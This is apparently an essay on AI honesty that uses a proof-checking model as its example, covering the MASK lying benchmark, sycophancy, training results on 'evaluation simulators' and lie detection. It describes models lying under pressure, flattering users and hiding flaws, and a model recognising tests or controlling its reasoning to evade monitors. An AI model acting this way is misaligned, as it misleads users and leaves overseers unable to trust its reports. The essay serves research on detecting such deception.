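A checker that believes line 2 and answers "correct" has made an honest mistake. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses football referees to separate honesty from truthfulness. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report a player offside and he repeats it, his call is honest but not truthful. A second referee wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their accurate report and disallows a good goal. He is honest too, although he had all the information he needed. A model is like the first referee if the user mistypes the proof, and like the second if it has the right text but mistakes 12 for a prime.

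A contradiction between a model's reasoning and its verdict does not prove that it lied either. Magistral wrote that its step was invalid while taking it, which a model trying to deceive would be unlikely to do.

Sycophancy overlaps with deception. Suppose a user writes that she is proud of her proof, and the model answers "correct". If it treated her confidence as evidence and changed its mind, it is sincere but too easily swayed. If it still believes line 2 is false but wants to please her by making her think otherwise, it is deceiving her. It may also have learned to give agreeable replies without aiming to influence what she believes, as some people say "lovely" about every present. A neutral question can reveal a belief that the model didn't report, but not why it didn't report it. To find out, we could tell the model that she has already found the counterexample n = 6. If it was trying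 to hide the fault from her, it no longer has a reason to answer "correct".

Role-play lacks the aim to mislead. When a user asks the model to play a schoolboy who trusts line 2, she knows the opinions are the schoolboy's. The same goes for a request to argue a side, such as "Make the best case you can for this proof." But the text may reach someone who doesn't know about the request. If the user wants a glowing report on the proof to send to an editor, the model's false statements may deceive him. To decide whether the model shares the user's aim of misleading him, we could see whether it tells him the truth when he asks it directly.

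A checker can also mislead without asserting anything false. "Line 1 is right, and line 3 follows from line 2" is true of the proof about 12, yet most readers would take it as approval. The definition of deception used here does not cover such omissions, and Ren and colleagues also exclude them from their benchmark.

### How MASK tests for lies

The benchmark, called MASK, compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when nothing pushes it towards a false answer. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a factual statement such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. In most cases, the researchers could have given our checker a similar test:

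1. Ask three times, in neutral words, whether the proof is correct.
2. Ask two related questions, such as whether 12 can divide n² without dividing n, and whether a number that divides a product must divide one of its factors.
3. If the answers fit together, treat them as showing the model's belief. If not, record that it has none.
4. Give the model a reason to misstate that belief. For example, tell it that it works for the proof's author, whose grant depends on a good report, and have an editor ask whether the proof is correct.
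5. Use another language model to sort the reply into "correct", "incorrect" or no clear answer, then compare it with the belief.

| Neutral answers | Reply under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All imply that the proof is wrong | "Correct" | Lie |
| All imply that the proof is wrong | "Incorrect" | Honest |
| All imply that the proof is wrong | "Experts may differ" | Evasive |
| All imply that the proof is correct | "Correct" | Honest but inaccurate |
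| Inconsistent | Any reply | No belief |

Ren and colleagues run the pressure prompt before the neutral questions, but they can't call the reply a lie until they also have the answers to those questions. They leave out prompts that claim to offer new evidence, because these might change the model's belief. For example, they would exclude a prompt telling the checker that the course textbook states line 2 for all whole numbers.

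Separating belief from statement showed that larger models had more true beliefs but tended to contradict them more often under pressure. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. An ordinary test of accuracy would have missed the second result.

The method is weakest where it infers a lie from a contradiction. Ren and colleagues build the intent to mislead into the scenarios but do not check whether the model has it. Three matching answers are also weak evidence of belief. If a checker with no settled view happens to reject the proof three times and then passes it under pressure, MASK may record mere inconsistency as a lie. The pressure may also have changed what the model believed, since the statement and the neutral answers come from different prompts.

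Ren and colleagues looked for independent support for their labels by following up GPT-4o's replies with a question designed to remove the pressure. Excluding evasive replies, its admissions of lying matched the labels in 83.6% of cases. This supports the labels, but not strongly, because a model can recognise a false statement in a transcript without remembering any intention to deceive.

The usual score is also easy to misread. It is the percentage of examples on which the model does not lie, so evasive replies and missing beliefs raise it. These make up about 25–35% of responses, depending on the model, according to Scale Labs' public leaderboard page, *MASK*. A model that is honest in 50% of cases, lies in 20% and is evasive or has no belief in the other 30% would score 80, although 29% of its clear statements (20 out of 70) were lies. In a forum discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a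 reader suggested counting only honest replies and lies. The reply was that an appendix already gives a version of the score that drops the cases without a belief but keeps the evasive ones. Dropping the cases without a belief makes sense for our purposes, since a checker with no belief about line 2 has had no chance to be honest about it.

### Recent results

In March 2025, Ren and colleagues reported that ten leading models lied at rates ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. On the leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, honesty scores range from about 42 to 96. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95.3, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 49.7.

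Newer models do not always do better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of test results that Anthropic published in April 2026, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. The pressure came from system prompts, which are the instructions a business gives a model before the user's first message. Mythos 5.1 more often complied when these prompts asked it to assert claims it knew were false, if it judged that the claims would do little harm.

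That behaviour is somewhere between following instructions and deception. Some of the prompts in MASK also ask for the falsehood outright. If a tutoring company tells the checker to praise every proof, a student who can't see this instruction ends up with a false belief about her proof, even though the praise was the company's idea. We could describe the model as obeying the company or as deceiving the student, and both may be true.

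Developers also disagree about how much a poor score matters. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical forum post, xAI's own tests gave Grok Code Fast 1 a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, against the company's limit of 50%. The company argued in its defence that people would use the model mainly for coding, not as a general assistant. That would be a weak defence for a proof checker, which is also a specialised tool but is useless if it doesn't report the faults it finds.

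### When a liar looks sincere

Setting deception aside may seem to exclude the cases where we most need to know what a model believes. An editor can learn what a sincere checker thinks of the proof from its verdict, but he needs some other way to find out if the checker is hiding the fault in line 2. The exception for lying also seems hard to apply. McCarthy drops the presumption of sincerity when there is reason to ascribe a goal that involves lying, but a competent liar avoids giving any such reason.

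MASK cannot solve this problem, because it relies on the neutral answers being honest. Suppose a checker recognises the neutral questions as part of a test, lies in answer to all of them, and then repeats the lie under pressure. Its answers agree, so MASK classifies it as honest but inaccurate.

Reading the model's reasoning may not help either. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the content of its extended reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. When it monitored the model's use inside the company, it found no long-horizon strategic deception. That is reassuring, but less so than it would be for a model that could not control its reasoning.

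The objection is a good reason not to assume that a particular model is sincere when a lie would do serious harm. It doesn't show that we should define belief differently. We can use sincere mathematicians to explain what it is to believe that line 2 is false, then ask whether a suspect checker has that belief. The explanation doesn't guarantee that we can find out.

### What training can't guarantee

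One might hope to avoid the problem by training models to be honest. Friedl and colleagues study this as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" means hidden from the person asking. The task is to train a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers cannot check. They count an answer as honest if it is the one the system considers most probable.

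Suppose a mathematician trains a checker on short proofs, which she always judges correctly, and rewards each verdict she agrees with. The checker could learn to report whether the proof is sound, or it could learn to report whether she would judge it sound. During training, both policies give the same verdicts and so earn the same reward. But on a 300-page proof with a flaw that she would miss, the honest checker answers "incorrect", while the other answers "correct", even if it has found the flaw. Friedl and colleagues call a system of the second kind an evaluation simulator.

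Their main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances, and that the training method does not favor any particular system among those that perform optimally throughout training. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. Additional correct feedback of the same kind would not help, because both systems would fit it perfectly.

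The result is worse if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. Suppose the mathematician passes every bad proof whose conclusion is true. A checker then gets its reward for passing the proof about 10 and loses it for honestly rejecting the proof. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every system capable enough to perform optimally in all circumstances will be dishonest in this situation. Random mistakes are less harmful because a checker can't learn to exploit them.

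The proofs depend on several simplifications:

- The system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so "line 2 is true" means the same to both.
- The system is never mistaken about what it directly observes.
- Each question asks for the value of one variable, and the answer is a single best guess.
- For the result about predictable mistakes, the system's answer affects nothing except its own reward.

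The last condition does not hold for our publishing system, where the verdict determines whether the proof is published. Dropping the first condition would probably make honesty harder to achieve, or even to define. If the checker thought about proofs using concepts that matched none of ours, it would be unclear what would count as an honest answer about line 2.

The main theorem shows that training cannot guarantee honesty if it rewards behaviour alone and has no preference among equally capable systems. Despite the paper's title, this does not mean that nobody can discover what a model believes. The theorem also doesn't establish how often real training produces evaluation simulators. A real method might favour honest systems, perhaps because they are easier to learn, or it might favour simulators. Friedl and colleagues also leave open the possibility of using feedback based on a model's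 internal states. Probes could provide such feedback, but researchers fit probes to statements they can label themselves, so a probe might learn to detect what the researchers would call true, and the same ambiguity could return.

Mathematics partly avoids this problem. When Lean evaluates a formal proof, it does not become less reliable as the proof gets longer, so a model checking the proof gains nothing by predicting Lean's mistakes about whether the proof follows from the axioms. But people can still misjudge what the formal statement means.

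An evaluation simulator gives the answer that would win approval. It may have no aim concerning what anyone believes, so it need not be a deceiver in the strict sense and is more like a flatterer. The editor who publishes the flawed proof is still as badly off as if the system had meant to deceive.

### When to stop assuming sincerity

Setting deliberate deception aside helps us work out what "believes" should mean when we apply it to a model, and assuming sincerity is a sensible default in everyday use. A student who asks about the proof about 12 in a neutrally worded prompt that doesn't reward approval has no special reason to suspect a lie. We should stop assuming sincerity when the model's instructions or training give it something to gain from a false verdict, when it has lied in similar tests, when its actions contradict its words, or when a lot depends on the verdict and nobody can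 check it.

Some of the model's verdicts remain useful even if we stop assuming it is sincere. Suppose half the proofs a checker sees are flawed and it judges 95% of each kind correctly. If it is sincere, a proof it calls correct has a 95% chance of being sound. If it hides 40% of the flaws it finds, it will pass 43% of the flawed proofs, and the chance that a proof it passes is sound falls to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.43), or about 69%. But a proof it rejects still has about a 92% chance of being flawed, since this checker has no motive to reject good proofs. An editor who suspects it of wanting proofs accepted should therefore get a second opinion on its approvals before its rejections.

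Researchers are developing two ways to deal with a model's false statements, which Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) call honesty elicitation and lie detection in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. Honesty elicitation changes the prompt or the network so that the model answers truthfully, and lie detection classifies a given answer as true or false. Earlier studies tested such methods on models that researchers had trained to lie or hide information. Casademunt and colleagues use censored models instead, because models trained to lie for an experiment may not resemble models that became dishonest in other ways.

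We could first test the checker in the publishing system by giving the same proof to fresh instances that have no incentive to approve it. If they reject it because of line 2, and the checker avoids the false theorem when it writes code, we have good grounds for saying that the checker believes line 2 is false and reported otherwise. To say that it did this to get the proof accepted, we would also need to show that it reports the error when getting the proof accepted is no longer its job.
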